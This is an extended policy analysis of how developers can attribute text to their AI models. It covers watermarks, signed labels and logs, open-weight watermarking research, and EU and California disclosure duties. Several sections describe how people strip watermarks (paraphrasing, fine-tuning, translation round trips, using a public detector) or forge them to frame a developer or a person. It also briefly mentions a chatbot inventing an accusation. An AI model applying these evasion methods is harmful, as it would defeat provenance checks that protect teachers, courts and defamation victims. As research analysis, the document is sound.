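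The reply to Sadasivan's theorem is that longer texts contain more evidence. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) explains an earlier result by some of the same researchers, that the number of independent samples a detector needs grows in proportion to 1/γ², where γ is the distance between the two sources. Halving the distance quadruples the amount of text needed, but some amount is enough as long as the distance isn't zero.

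This helps a social media moderator who can examine hundreds of posts from one account more than it helps a teacher with a single essay. *Who Wrote This?* adds that the error does not automatically approach zero as a text gets longer, since extra sentences may add little new evidence. The result also concerns telling AI writing from human writing, whereas a developer has to tell its own model's text from everyone else's. If a rewrite has removed every trace of the developer's key, more of the same text won't help identify the developer.

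The theorems concern people determined to remove a watermark, and many users aren't. A student who pastes a chatbot's answer into an assignment leaves the whole watermark in place. Suppose a detector finds 80 percent of unedited essays and 17 percent of those with a quarter of the words changed. If one student in five edits that much and the rest change nothing, it would still find 67 percent of the essays. Zhang and colleagues accept that weak watermarks are useful because they make cheating and misinformation more expensive or inconvenient. However, a developer that must answer individual requests will mostly see disputed texts, whose writers had the most reason to edit.

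### Forged marks

A forged mark makes the detector wrongly attribute text to the developer's model. *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* (2025) calls a watermark unforgeable if nobody without the secret key can feasibly produce text that the detector accepts as watermarked.

Many watermarks fall short of this. Sadasivan and colleagues showed in 2023 that an outsider could infer enough of a green-list pattern from a model's answers to compose text that the detector flagged. Puccetti describes later work in which outsiders used repeated queries to a marked model to forge its mark and to remove it more effectively. Forgery therefore requires neither a stolen key nor a contact inside the company. Puccetti still puts watermarks one step below "unlearnable" on his five-point scale, because outsiders can learn them only in part and with considerable expertise.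 He rates signed file labels as unlearnable.

A forger could use a false yes to frame the developer. If someone publishes a racist pamphlet or instructions for a crime with a forged Claude mark in the text, journalists who check it will wrongly conclude that Claude was probably involved. The defamed woman could lose months pursuing a company that had nothing to do with the accusation.

Someone can also use a forged mark to frame another person. For example, someone who wants to discredit a genuine leaked letter could circulate a version that carries a chatbot's mark, and a positive result from the checker would then support the claim that the letter is fake. Forged marks would be more dangerous if marks contained a number identifying the user, because they could then point to a named person.

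Forgery also limits how much a match can prove. With a detection rate of 80 percent and a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, a match multiplies the odds that the model was involved by 80,000. Developers measure that false positive rate on text from people who aren't trying to trigger the detector. If one in 1,000 of the disputed texts that the model did not write carries a forged mark, the multiplier falls to about 800, and improving the detector's statistics can't raise it much.

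Developers can make forgery harder by selecting the secret key at random, as *Mitigating Watermark Forgery* proposes, so that someone who collects a model's answers has no single pattern to learn. They can also restrict access to the detector, as Anthropic does for text, because forgers can use a public detector to check whether they have succeeded. A public detector also helps people remove marks. In Harel-Canada and colleagues' experiments, edits meant to remove a mark succeeded in 36 percent of cases if the editor could stop when the detector's score was lowest, compared with 26 percent without that information. A law that requires a public text checker would therefore make the checker somewhat less reliable.

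### Surviving edits or resisting forgery

Some forgers don't need to learn the pattern. Suppose a chatbot writes a 200-token summary describing a vaccine as safe, and somebody changes "safe" to "unsafe" in three places. If each score depends on five tokens, the edits affect at most 15 of the 200 scores. The detector still finds a strong mark and correctly reports that the chatbot was involved, but the text now contains a claim the chatbot never made.

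Puccetti's study centres on the trade-off between surviving edits and resisting forgery. A mark that survives ordinary editing also survives malicious editing, so people can alter the text and keep the mark. A signed label resists this, because any change to the text invalidates it, but it is easy to strip. Puccetti concludes that no single method meets both requirements.

Puccetti recommends using both marks for general-purpose text generators, but explains why this does not fully work. A forger can remove the label from a document and then alter the text, which still carries the watermark. A checker would then find a watermark without a label, just as it would if an honest user had copied a paragraph into an email. A developer that confirms its involvement whenever it finds either mark would do so for the altered vaccine text, while one that requires both would miss nearly all copied text.

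Cryptographers are trying to build a mark that both survives editing and resists forgery. *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* (2025) hides a digital signature inside a watermark. This prevents forgery but tolerates less editing than the watermark alone, because a damaged signature can't be verified. The proof covers an idealised model in which every token is equally likely. *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025) proves that a mark could survive editing, resist forgery and be publicly checkable if certain components existed, including a reliable way to turn content into numbers that stay stable when the content is edited.

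*Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) defines the goal as a test that a text should pass if it contains a long enough stretch that is close to something the model wrote, and that nobody should be able to make a text pass without such a stretch. Such a mark would stop people from putting a developer's watermark on their own text. It would probably not stop the vaccine edit, because a summary with three changed words is still very close to the original.

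A more modest approach is to report that a text has changed. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) combines watermarks so that one check can address both where a text came from and whether someone has tampered with it. If the developer has logged the output, it can also show which words someone changed.

### What a duty to answer can ask for

If the law treated a detected watermark as the developer's admission that its model produced a text, a forger could create a false admission by adding the watermark to other text. A duty to confirm should therefore require the developer to report what it found, such as a watermark, a signed label or a matching log entry, and allow it to add that the text may have changed since. Because watermarks can be forged, a school or court should not punish anyone on the basis of a watermark alone.

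Rewording a model's output may leave the developer with nothing to confirm. Anthropic writes that if someone replaces every word, it is "arguable" whether the text is still AI-generated. This is reasonable if a person did the rewriting and the question is who chose the words.

Plagiarism, though, involves more than wording. Suppose a student asks Claude for an essay and rewrites every sentence by hand. She has engaged with the text more than someone who copies it, but Claude still chose the argument, the examples and their order. Schools don't accept an encyclopedia article that a student has reworded without credit, and they have the same reason to object here. Puccetti suggests that at some point editing reduces the AI's role to assistance, and he uses a change to half the words as the limit, which he admits is arbitrary. He adds that the content should count too, but that he knows of no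 method that measures it.

Anthropic's argument fails if a second chatbot does the rewriting, because no person chose the words of either version. Anthropic's detector would find no mark, but the second chatbot's developer might find its own. A teacher who asked only Anthropic would get an accurate "no match" for an essay written entirely by AI.

In disinformation, the wording matters even less. A false story about a polling station does the same harm however it is worded, and paraphrasing an accusation of theft does not help the woman accused. She and the moderators need to know where the story came from.

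Moderators have one advantage, because a campaign produces a lot of text that can be tested together. Suppose a campaign publishes fifty posts of 60 tokens each, all from a model with a watermark like OpenAI's, and rewording has left 43 percent of the signal. A single post would have an average z-score of about 0.75, which is useless as evidence. Tested together, the 3,000 tokens would score about 5.3, which ordinary writing would reach by chance less than once in ten million tries. For this to work, the moderators must know which posts belong together, and the developer must agree to check them as a group. It fails if the campaign has used an unmarked model to rewrite everything, because the posts then have no signal to combine.

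## Models whose weights anyone can download

A campaign can get an unmarked model by downloading one. Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and others publish the weights, the billions of numbers a model learns in training, of some of their language models. Anyone with a suitable computer can run these open-weight models without the developer's involvement. Many people call them open-source, although strictly the developer of an open-source model must also disclose how it trained the model and on what data.

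Logs and ordinary text watermarks can both trace text only when the developer runs the model. DeepSeek can log what its own chat service writes, but it doesn't see what somebody writes with a downloaded copy. Ordinary text watermarks are added by the software that picks each word, not stored in the weights, so people who run the model themselves can use software that leaves the watermark out.

Signed labels on files are also less reliable when the model runs on the user's computer. The software would need the developer's private key to sign a file there, and a user who extracted the key could sign anything in the developer's name. The EU's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* relaxes its rule on keeping signing keys confidential in this situation.

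### Building the mark into the weights

Researchers have therefore tried to change the weights so that the model produces marked text whatever software runs it. Puccetti calls this structural marking and suggests it for open-weight models.

Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, change only the model's last layer. This layer is a large table of numbers, U, with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The earlier layers condense the text so far into a list of numbers, h, and multiplying U by h gives every token its raw score. OpenStamp adds a second table to the first:

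new scores = (U + ΔW) h, where ΔW = G S P

P rearranges h so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. S uses the result to select one of a fixed set of secret green lists, or in practice a blend of several. G raises the score of every token on the selected list, as in Kirchenbauer and colleagues' scheme. The product of the three is a single table the same size as U, so the developer adds it to U and publishes only the sum, which leaves no separate step for a user to switch off.

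To check a text, the developer compares how likely each of its T tokens is under the marked model and under the original:

score = (1/T) Σ ln(p_marked / p_original)

Suppose the mark raises the probability of "grey" from 0.35 to 0.45 and lowers that of "overcast" from 0.40 to 0.33. Each "grey" in such a place adds 0.25 to the sum, and each "overcast" subtracts 0.19. The marked model produces the favoured words more often, so its text has a higher average than unmarked text.

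Bakshi and colleagues tested 200-token passages from two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, the detector found more than 99 percent of the passages. After another model paraphrased them, the detector found 91 percent of Llama's and 79 percent of Mistral's. Without P, those rates fell to 76 and 73 percent, which suggests that tying the lists to meaning helps.

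OpenStamp requires the developer to keep the original U secret, because anyone who had it could put it back and remove the mark. It therefore can't protect a model whose unmarked weights are already public. The team published marked versions of four popular models, but these can serve only as demonstrations, since the originals are still available. The score also has no fixed distribution for unmarked text, because its typical value varies with the source of the text. The developer can set a threshold from samples, but has no formula for the false positive rate on other kinds of writing.

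A second approach is to train the model to produce the watermark itself. The developer trains a "student" model to imitate the word probabilities of a watermarked "teacher" model, then publishes the student. In *OpenMarkX*, Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that a student learns a fixed green-list rule only partly. The chance that the detector ranked a marked text above an unmarked one was 99 percent for the teacher and 84 percent for the student.

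Their own method, OpenMark, uses a small neural network to set which tokens to favour, based on the previous ten words. The team trains it together with the student, so the rule moves towards patterns the student can learn. The developer keeps the network as its detector, which found 92 percent of marked passages at a false positive rate of 1 percent.

Marks of this kind can also be used to distinguish models. Xue and colleagues marked three models separately and ran each detector on passages from all three. The detectors flagged 91 to 92 percent of passages from their own models and 0.4 to 1.3 percent of passages from the others.

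### What happens when people change the model

People who download a model often change it. They may compress it by storing each weight with fewer digits so that it fits on a smaller computer, merge it with another model by blending the two sets of weights, or fine-tune it by training it further on text they choose. They can do any of this without intending to remove a watermark.

The table shows what Xue and colleagues found for OpenMark in Llama 3 8B. The last column adds the chance that the model was involved after a "no match" result, assuming a 50% chance before the test.

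| Change after release | Detection rate at 1% false positives | Chance of involvement after "no match" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 7% |
| Compression | 77–91% | 8–19% |
| 300 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics | 43% | 37% |
| Even merge with the unmarked original | 28% | 42% |
| 1,500 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics | 17% | 46% |

The merge figure is probably too pessimistic for a developer that never publishes the unmarked original, because nobody else could do that merge. Fine-tuning is the greater threat to the watermark. Ordinary text contains favoured and unfavoured words in their natural proportions, so training on it teaches the model to use the unfavoured words again. When Xue and colleagues fine-tuned a watermarked model on watermarked text instead, the watermark survived.

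*Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) tested five older watermarks in Llama-2-7B. Most survived compression of the model almost unharmed. But after 500 steps of fine-tuning all the weights on general web text, the detector identified only 9 to 48 percent of the model's passages, even at a lenient false positive rate of 5 percent.

A watermark fades fastest in the type of writing that the fine-tuning covers. Bakshi and colleagues fine-tuned a watermarked Llama model to follow instructions and still found the watermark in all of its continuations of news articles, but in only 70 percent of its answers to instructions. The lower figure is more relevant to chatbots, since people mostly use them by giving instructions.

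More training on marked text makes the mark last longer. Gloaguen and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on 9 billion marked tokens instead of the usual 40 million. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics, the detector found 81 to 91 percent of passages, compared with 48 percent for the usual training. Fine-tuning on general web text still cut the rate to about 60 percent, and the researchers warn that the approach would be expensive for a large model. *MarkTune* (2025) describes another kind of extra training, which strengthens a mark made by adding random noise to some of the weights. Detection rates came close to those of watermarks applied during sampling, and the mark was robust to changes in the weights.

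Puccetti points out that fine-tuning takes powerful hardware that the average user may not have. But one person with the hardware can upload the altered model for others to use.

### Guessing the model from the text alone

If a text has no mark, a developer can still look for unintended traces of the model. One approach is to train a classifier on many samples from each candidate model. Another is to feed the text to a model and measure the probability it assigns to each word, on the theory that a model assigns unusually high probabilities to the words in its own writing.

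According to Puccetti, the second approach works best when the testing model is similar to the one that wrote the text. An outside investigator usually doesn't know which model that was, but a developer asked about its own model knows which one to use. The developer still doesn't know the prompt, though. If a user told the model to write like an angry teenager, the same model may assign the text a low probability without that instruction.

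Identifying which model wrote a text is harder than detecting that AI wrote it, and the excellent results for Pangram and GPTZero are for detection. Puccetti notes that methods for identifying human authors consistently fell short when researchers applied them to AI text. There are also many candidate models. Gloaguen and colleagues cite almost 200,000 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, as evidence that people commonly publish edited versions. A classifier trained on ten models will name one of the ten even when an eleventh model or a person wrote the text, unless it has a "none of these" option. That error would do the most harm in a dispute over liability.

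Sound may leave stronger traces than text, as Pindrop's work on the fake Biden calls suggests.

The Code makes such forensic detection optional, and a developer that offers it may restrict the results to verified experts. The drafters judged that the methods were not mature enough to meet the AI Act's standards of effectiveness, reliability, robustness and interoperability. Puccetti's study suggests why, since detectors that do well on curated test sets do worse in real use, paraphrasing defeats many of them, and people can train open models specifically to evade them. The best commercial detectors have narrowed the gap between test and real-world performance in judging whether a text is AI-written, but not in identifying which model wrote it.

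### What the developer can truthfully answer

Suppose the woman in the defamation case asks DeepSeek whether one of its models wrote the accusations. The company could search the log of its own chat service, if it keeps one, and test the text for a watermark, if it had built one into the published weights. If neither check found a match, the honest answer would be that the company found no match in its own service and cannot see what other people do with the model.

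A developer would be justified in denying that its model produced an output only in unusual cases, such as when the text is older than the model, or when the disputed item is a recording and the model produces only text. Otherwise, the developer can't find out what happened on computers it doesn't control.

A "no match" from the mark is hard to interpret because the developer doesn't know whether somebody has changed the model. As the table shows, the chance of involvement after this result can be 7 percent or 46 percent. Even in the worst case, with a detection rate of 17 percent and a false positive rate of 1 percent, a match still raises even odds to 17 to 1, or a probability of about 94 percent.

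But a confirmation would tell the woman only which model produced the accusations, and anybody could have used that model. ElevenLabs could find the user behind the Biden calls in its customer records, but somebody running a downloaded model may have no account with its developer, may have received the file from a friend, and may be using a version that a stranger fine-tuned.

Confirming that an open model produced a text shows little about the developer's conduct, because anyone with the weights can remove the model's safeguards and have it write something vile that carries a genuine watermark. Gloaguen and colleagues consider forged watermarks a minor problem for open models, since nobody needs to forge one. With a closed model, a vile text with a genuine watermark would at least suggest that the company's safeguards had failed.

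A developer's mark can also appear in text from a model the developer did not build. Puccetti describes experiments in which researchers mixed marked text into a new model's training data. Making 5 percent of the data marked text was enough to leave a detectable trace in the new model's writing, and another team's method needed only 1 percent. If somebody trains an open model on Claude's answers, Anthropic's detector could in principle find a weak Claude mark in text that Claude did not write.

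A company that runs an open model for others can answer more easily than the model's developer. A firm that builds a writing app on Llama sees the outputs, knows its customers and controls the software that picks the words, so it can keep a log and apply an ordinary watermark. But if a text is unmarked, the firm is hard to find because nothing in the text identifies it.

The developer also could not report an incident without being asked, as Anthropic did after the false police tip, because it would not know that one had happened.

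### What the rules ask of open models

EU law places the marking duty mainly on the company that offers an AI system to the public, even if the system is built on somebody else's model. A developer that publishes a model without a system may choose to sign the Code. The Code encourages model developers to watermark at the model level and to provide a detector before release, but does not require either.

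It also relaxes one rule for signatories that release systems or models under free and open-source licences. Other signatories must forbid users to remove signed labels and similar metadata, but these need only tell users in the documentation that leaving the marks in place is best practice. A ban would conflict with licences that let people modify the software as they like, and a developer could hardly enforce it against people it can't identify.

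California also regulates websites that offer models for download. The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* requires large developers to put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio their systems generate. From 1 January 2027, a 2025 amendment, the California Legislature's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)*, forbids hosting platforms from knowingly offering systems that do not place these disclosures. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains that this covers any site or app from which Californians can download a system's source code or weights, free or paid.

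The duty doesn't cover text, so a site can keep offering language models without any mark. It may not cover every image model either. The California Legislature applies the act to developers whose systems have more than a million monthly visitors, a measure that suits a website better than a file people run at home. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* describes a pending bill, SB 1000, that would remove the threshold.

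When somebody uploads a system, the host can check whether it places the disclosure, but can't stop users from deleting that part of the code after they download it. The law will therefore probably make unmarked image generators harder to find without affecting people determined to have one.

### The dispute over a condition of release

Knott and colleagues' 2023 proposal would make a reliable detection tool a condition of releasing any model to the public. A company that keeps its weights private could meet that condition by logging every output. An open developer has no log of what other people generate with its model, and the watermarks it can build into the weights do not reliably survive ordinary fine-tuning. If a reliable tool must still work after such changes, the condition would in effect ban open models.

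Puccetti opposes restricting open models to make detection easier, arguing that they support research and spread the technology more widely. His examples include models from universities as well as companies. A ban on open models would leave outsiders dependent on a few closed companies. It would also favor those companies because developers of open models can't tell whether a given output came from their model.

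Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *AI content detection in the emerging information ecosystem*, accept that the rule is harder to enforce for open models, since copies multiply and users can remove the code that supports detection. Instead of an exemption, they recommend that regulators prevent developers from publishing the weights of new frontier models, the most capable ones. They also argue that open models give people who want to evade detection a place to practise. Tech Policy Press' *How to Regulate Unsecured "Open-Source" AI*, a commentary by a former Meta employee, also opposed exemptions for open models while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act.

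The case for a ban is weak if attribution is the only reason for it. Developers can't recall the models they have already published, and those models can write a school essay or reword a chatbot's answer until its watermark is undetectable. Stopping the next release would deprive researchers of a better model, but people who want to evade detection could still use the existing ones. Whether frontier weights are dangerous for other reasons is a separate question, and Knott and colleagues rely partly on work about those wider risks.

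A smaller duty would avoid most of the drawbacks. Lawmakers could require developers of new open models to build in the best available mark, keep a detector running and publish its detection rates before and after fine-tuning, but allow release even if the mark can be removed. In OpenStamp, Bakshi and colleagues found that marking a model caused no significant loss of accuracy on three standard tests, which suggests that a mark need not make a model worse. A university group could still struggle to maintain a detector for years, so a public body might have to run it instead.

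### Whether a duty on closed models alone would help

The best open models now trail the best closed ones by some months. That gap offers little protection for most disputed texts, because writing a persuasive false accusation doesn't require the latest model. Gloaguen and colleagues warned in early 2025 that if open models kept catching up, malicious users could avoid any watermarked service by switching to an open model.

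How much this matters depends on how many students switch, and which ones. Suppose a detector finds 67 percent of the essays students write with a marked chatbot, as in the earlier example where one student in five edits heavily. If one student in ten moves to an unmarked open model, the detector finds 60 percent of all AI-written essays. If half move, it finds about 34 percent. Most students will probably stay with the chatbot they already use, since running a good open model takes effort and equipment. But a student who wants to avoid detection may need only a website that offers an unmarked model.

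Professional disinformation is different, because a campaign can set up an open model once and use it for every post. Srinivasan concludes that watermarking can realistically aim to make evasion harder, so that people can identify most AI-generated content, but that it will be of limited use where the stakes are high. The same is true of a duty that covers only closed models.

Open models weaken the case for the duty less when the question is only whether a given company's model produced the output. If a teacher asks whether ChatGPT wrote an essay, unmarked open models don't make OpenAI's answer less accurate, though they do make "no match" weaker evidence that the student wrote the essay herself. The answer keeps its full value when the dispute is about a particular company's product, such as when a chatbot invents an accusation in reply to a harmless question and the victim wants to hold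 the company to account.

New abilities usually appear first in closed models. If a harmful act requires the most capable model available, a closed developer probably ran that model and has the logs. Open models catch up some months later, but by then closed developers usually have a more capable model.

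## From a 2023 proposal to legal duties in Europe and California

In October 2023, Knott and eleven colleagues, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, proposed that a company should not be allowed to release a generative AI model to the public until it had demonstrated a reliable detector for the model's output. After release, anyone would be able to submit any item to the detector free of charge and learn whether the model had produced all or part of it.

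### The argument for a condition of release

Lawmakers were already placing duties on people who spread AI content. The EU's draft AI Act, for example, required people who published deepfakes to label them. Knott and colleagues thought this useful but insufficient, because readers can't count on everyone to obey. Students who hide their use of a chatbot won't label their essays, nor will campaigns that invent news stories label them. A rule that works without their cooperation has to bind the developer, who can prepare the model for detection.

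In an earlier paper the researchers had argued that people have a general right to know whether a person or a machine wrote what they read. In October they relied on a more modest claim, comparing it to food labelling. Shoppers have no universal right to know what is in their food, but for some products their need is great enough to justify a rule. A teacher marking essays has a similar need. This claim is easier to defend than a general right, but it fits some kinds of output better than others. Hardly anyone needs to know whether a chatbot wrote a birthday poem, yet the developer has to prepare the model for all its output.

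To show that the rule was feasible, the researchers pointed to watermarks and especially to logging, which they felt deserved more attention. They noted that the companies that build the leading models already have great expertise in search. They advised lawmakers to require a reliable detector without naming a method, so that better techniques could replace the current ones. They did not discuss the privacy of the users whose conversations would be logged.

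The researchers expected few companies to need to build detectors. Many apps run on a small number of large models, and a model's detector also works on text from those apps, so only the model's developer would have to provide one. Simple spelling checkers would be exempt, as would models whose output stays inside one client company. Developers could recover some of the cost through advertising or build on open-source tools, and governments could pay for research. The researchers also weighed the cost of a detector against the problems of having none, such as extra work for teachers. Developers would benefit from detectors too, because a model trained repeatedly on its own output can deteriorate.

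The 2023 proposal is less satisfying on errors and evasion. It accepts that every detector makes mistakes and leaves the tolerable error rates to whoever interprets the law. It also expects people to evade detection by paraphrasing, so it requires only that a detector be reliable "in the current adversarial context". The hardest decision, how reliable a detector must be, is therefore left open. OpenAI's detector misses most passages in which someone has changed a quarter of the words. If no other detector did much better, a strict regulator would have to block every new chatbot, while a lenient one would approve a detector that most determined cheats could beat.

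The researchers also described how they wanted the tool to answer. For a short text, it would report a probability that the model wrote it, with a margin of error, and for a very short one it might decline to answer. For a longer text, it would mark the passages that the model had probably written. A document with a few scattered suggestions from a model would count as human-written, and one full of them as AI-written. This would give a teacher much more information than "match" or "no match".

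### What Article 50(2) requires

In July 2023 seven leading AI companies promised the White House they would watermark AI-generated sound and pictures. The promise left out text and committed the companies to a technique instead of a result. Knott and colleagues called it a good initiative but urged the EU to require a workable detection tool in the AI Act itself.

The final Act, adopted in June 2024, comes close to what they asked for. Article 50(2) requires a "provider", EU law's term for a company that offers an AI system under its own name, to ensure that the system's outputs are "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The provider's methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as this is technically feasible. Dino Pedreschi, one of the twelve researchers, later served as a vice-chair of the working group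 that drafted the part of the Code covering this article.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), dated 20 July, explain how the Commission reads the article. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission treats marking and detection as linked duties, so a developer that watermarks its text but gives nobody a way to find the watermark breaks the law. The detector must be available to people who may come across the output and must return a result they can read.

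The Act also requires that people receive this information no later than when they are first exposed to the content. The Commission takes "first exposure" to mean the moment when someone who wants to verify an item opens the detector, so the developer doesn't have to alert readers who never check. A literal reading could require a notice on every AI-written paragraph.

The European Commission wants detectors to follow a public standard and ideally to run on the user's device. Signed labels already work this way. Text watermarks can't yet, because the key used to detect them can usually also be used to add them, and a forger could extract it from software on a teacher's laptop. Where no standard exists, as with watermarks, developers may use their own detectors for the time being.

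A universal detector could also make attribution harder. Article 50(2) requires that people can recognise an output as AI-made, but not that the mark names the company. Today's one-company detectors identify the developer anyway, whereas a shared detector might comply by reporting only "AI-generated". That would be enough for the teacher, but not for a court deciding which company's model produced a text.

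The article sets no minimum detection rate. The Commission judges technical feasibility by an objective standard, so a small company can't excuse a poor detector by pointing to its limited resources. But no company has to adopt an experimental technique. If a research paper shows that a watermark survives paraphrasing, companies don't have to use it until it is mature enough to count as accepted good practice.

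### What falls outside the duty

The European Commission excludes computer code, including programmers' comments, from the marking requirement. A program that assembles a thousand posts from ready-made sentences therefore needs no mark, and the posts it produces carry none.

The duty also excludes single words, image captions and similarly short outputs, as well as messages that only other machines will process. An AI agent's web requests and browser actions don't count as content, but text that an agent produces for people to read does. Suppose the false murder tip had gone to a police force in France instead of Philadelphia. Submitting the form would be a browser action, which needs no mark. The text in the form would be for a detective to read, but if it were only a few words long, it would probably be too short to need a mark. So the article would have done little to help the police find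 out that an AI had written to them.

In the Commission's view, the exemption for standard editing does not cover changes that affect a text's meaning, style or intent, so developers must mark text that their AI has summarised or thoroughly rewritten. This partly solves the problem of rewording, because if a second chatbot rewrites an essay by ChatGPT, the second chatbot's developer has to mark the result.

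The exemption for translation leaves part of that gap open. A student could have an essay translated into Finnish and back, and neither translation would need a mark. The Code lists such translation cycles among the changes that marks should withstand where feasible, but a watermark in the choice of words can hardly survive them.

Some internal business material is exempt too, but only if it is strictly technical, meant for a limited group of professionals, and protected against leaving the company. A contractor's report to a client would not qualify.

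### Dates and fines in the EU

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, but an amendment gave developers of generative systems already on the market until 2 December to add marks and detectors. If one of these systems wrote an essay in October, its developer may have legally left the text unmarked. Nobody has to mark output from before 2 August.

A company that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. For small and medium-sized companies the lower figure applies, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €60,000. A ban on systems that make sexual images of people without their consent also took effect on 2 December (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). It carries a higher maximum fine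 of €35 million or 7 percent of turnover.

The EU's AI Office supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. National authorities supervise most other systems. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation may file a complaint.

### How the Code handles marks, logs and results

Article 50(2) leaves a lot to interpretation, and the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* turns it into specific measures. Signing the Code is voluntary and doesn't prove that a company obeys the law, but regulators will focus on whether signatories follow the Code and may reduce fines for those that do. Companies that don't sign have to show in some other way that they comply with the law, for example by comparing their own measures with the Code's, and can expect more requests for information.

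About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, and 266 by 18 November, according to the European Commission (2026). Of these, 103 signed the part on marking and detection, and the others signed only the rules for organisations that publish deepfakes or AI-written text. The 103 include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not ElevenLabs or DeepSeek. Article 50(2) still binds those two if they offer their systems in the EU.

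Signatories must put both a signed label and a watermark into pictures, sound, video and text documents such as PDFs. Plain text can't carry a label, so it needs only a watermark. Very short text is exempt, but free text above 200 tokens needs a watermark, even though the drafters acknowledge that detection may be less reliable than for very long text.

Many social media posts are shorter than 200 tokens. In the earlier example of a campaign of fifty 60-token posts, the developer could leave them all unmarked without breaching the Code. Most developers will probably mark short texts anyway, because the software adds the watermark word by word, before anyone knows how long the text will be.

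Under the Code, logging is optional and a log alone is not enough to comply, whereas under the 2023 proposal a log could have met the whole requirement. A signatory that keeps a log may store outputs only, and the Code creates no general duty to keep prompts. Users must have control over what the developer stores and for how long, and the developer must delete the outputs once they have served their purpose.

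These limits protect users' privacy, but they leave the log incomplete and without prompts, which makes it less useful for attributing outputs to a model or denying that the model produced them.

The Code is more helpful to someone who needs evidence that a check took place. On request, the developer has to provide the result as a signed download containing at least a hash of the item, an identifier for the detector, and the time. A newspaper that checks a suspicious recording can later prove which file it submitted and when. Nobody can attach the result to a different recording, because the hash wouldn't match. The result also has to indicate, where feasible, whether it is based on a signed label, a watermark or something else.

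The download doesn't have to include the detector's error rates, the models it covers, or the date marking began for each model. A signed report of no match on an essay from May 2026 would look official, and a reader who doesn't know when Anthropic began marking text could easily take it for a denial that an Anthropic model wrote the essay.

The drafters also considered what happens when a developer withdraws a detector, which matters because people may dispute a text years after a model wrote it. A replacement detector has to work at least as well and still recognise older marks. A company that stops offering its detector without replacing it, for example because it closes, has to give the tool to the authorities so that they can check older content.

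Checking a text for old watermarks makes false matches more likely, just as asking several companies does, because each extra check is another chance for one. If a developer changes its secret key once a year to make forgery harder, after five years its detector has to try five keys on a text of unknown date.

Signatories have to measure their detectors' error rates before release and regularly afterwards. The tests may include text from other companies' models, which would show how often a detector attributes text to the wrong developer. The Code sets no required rates, and developers use their own benchmarks where no recognised ones exist. Regulators can demand the documentation, but a teacher who wants to know the error rates depends on what the developer chooses to publish. Knott and colleagues wanted developers to demonstrate that a detector works before release, whereas in the EU developers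 do their own testing and regulators may look at the results later.

### California's narrower law

California's *AI Transparency Act* (2024) also took effect on 2 August 2026, after an amendment postponed it by seven months. A developer must offer a free public tool for assessing whether its system created or altered a picture, video or sound recording. Users can upload a file or enter a link, and the tool must display any information about the system that it finds in the file.

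The Act's requirements do not cover text, so they do not help a teacher with a suspicious essay or the woman accused of theft in an anonymous text. The Act fits the Moss clip better because the clip is a recording. A voice-cloning company whose system is open to Californians has to offer a tool that can check such a clip.

California goes further than the EU on attribution. The hidden disclosure in each file must include the developer's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, and a unique identifier, either directly or through a link. Signatories of the EU's Code only have to record that AI generated or altered the file, and the Code encourages them to add the company's name.

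SB 1000, the bill to remove the Act's threshold of one million monthly users, was still pending in August, when Morgan Lewis published *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). It became law on 30 September and took effect immediately, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). The Act now covers any generative system publicly accessible in California, including those of small start-ups and, in principle, small developers of open models.

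SB 1000 also replaces the "AI detection tool" with a "disclosure verification tool". The new name is more accurate, since the tool finds disclosures. Developers no longer have to offer users a visible label.

Another change requires the hidden disclosure to indicate whether the system created or altered the content. Cropping, resizing or changing the colours doesn't count as an alteration, so the disclosure shouldn't report one if ChatGPT only cropped a family photograph. If ChatGPT removed a lamp post from the photograph, the disclosure should report an alteration, not a creation.

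The amended law also deals with companies that license a system and disable the disclosure. A developer that knows of this has 72 hours to end the licence or notify the company, which then has 96 hours to repair the system or stop using it. If the company doesn't confirm that it has done one of these, the developer must report the company to the state's attorney general. The developer doesn't have to look for such cases, so it has little reason to find out what its licensees are doing.

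When the Act took effect, the penalty was $5,000 per violation, with each day counting separately. A developer that offered no tool for a year would owe about $1.8 million for that failure, which is very little for a large company and a small fraction of the largest EU fines. Only the attorney general and local government lawyers can sue. Morgan Lewis notes that the Act gives private individuals no right to sue, so Moss could not take a voice-cloning company to court for failing to provide the tool.

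Later stages of the Act could help in cases like Randy Fine's, where the recording is genuine. From 1 January 2027, large online platforms must show users the origin data they find in files and may not knowingly remove it. From 2028, manufacturers must make new cameras and recorders embed a hidden disclosure by default, as far as feasible, so a video like his would contain the manufacturer's name and the time of recording. In August, the state legislature was also considering AB 2713, a bill on how platforms display and preserve this data.

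### What the developer still doesn't have to answer

The EU and California have both adopted parts of the 2023 proposal, but each has left out something that would matter in a dispute.

| | Proposal by Knott and colleagues | EU, for signatories of the Code | California, after SB 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the duty cover text? | Yes | Yes, above 200 tokens | No |
| Is a log enough? | Yes, if the detector is reliable | No | No |
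| Must the mark name the developer? | No mark required | No, only encouraged | Yes |
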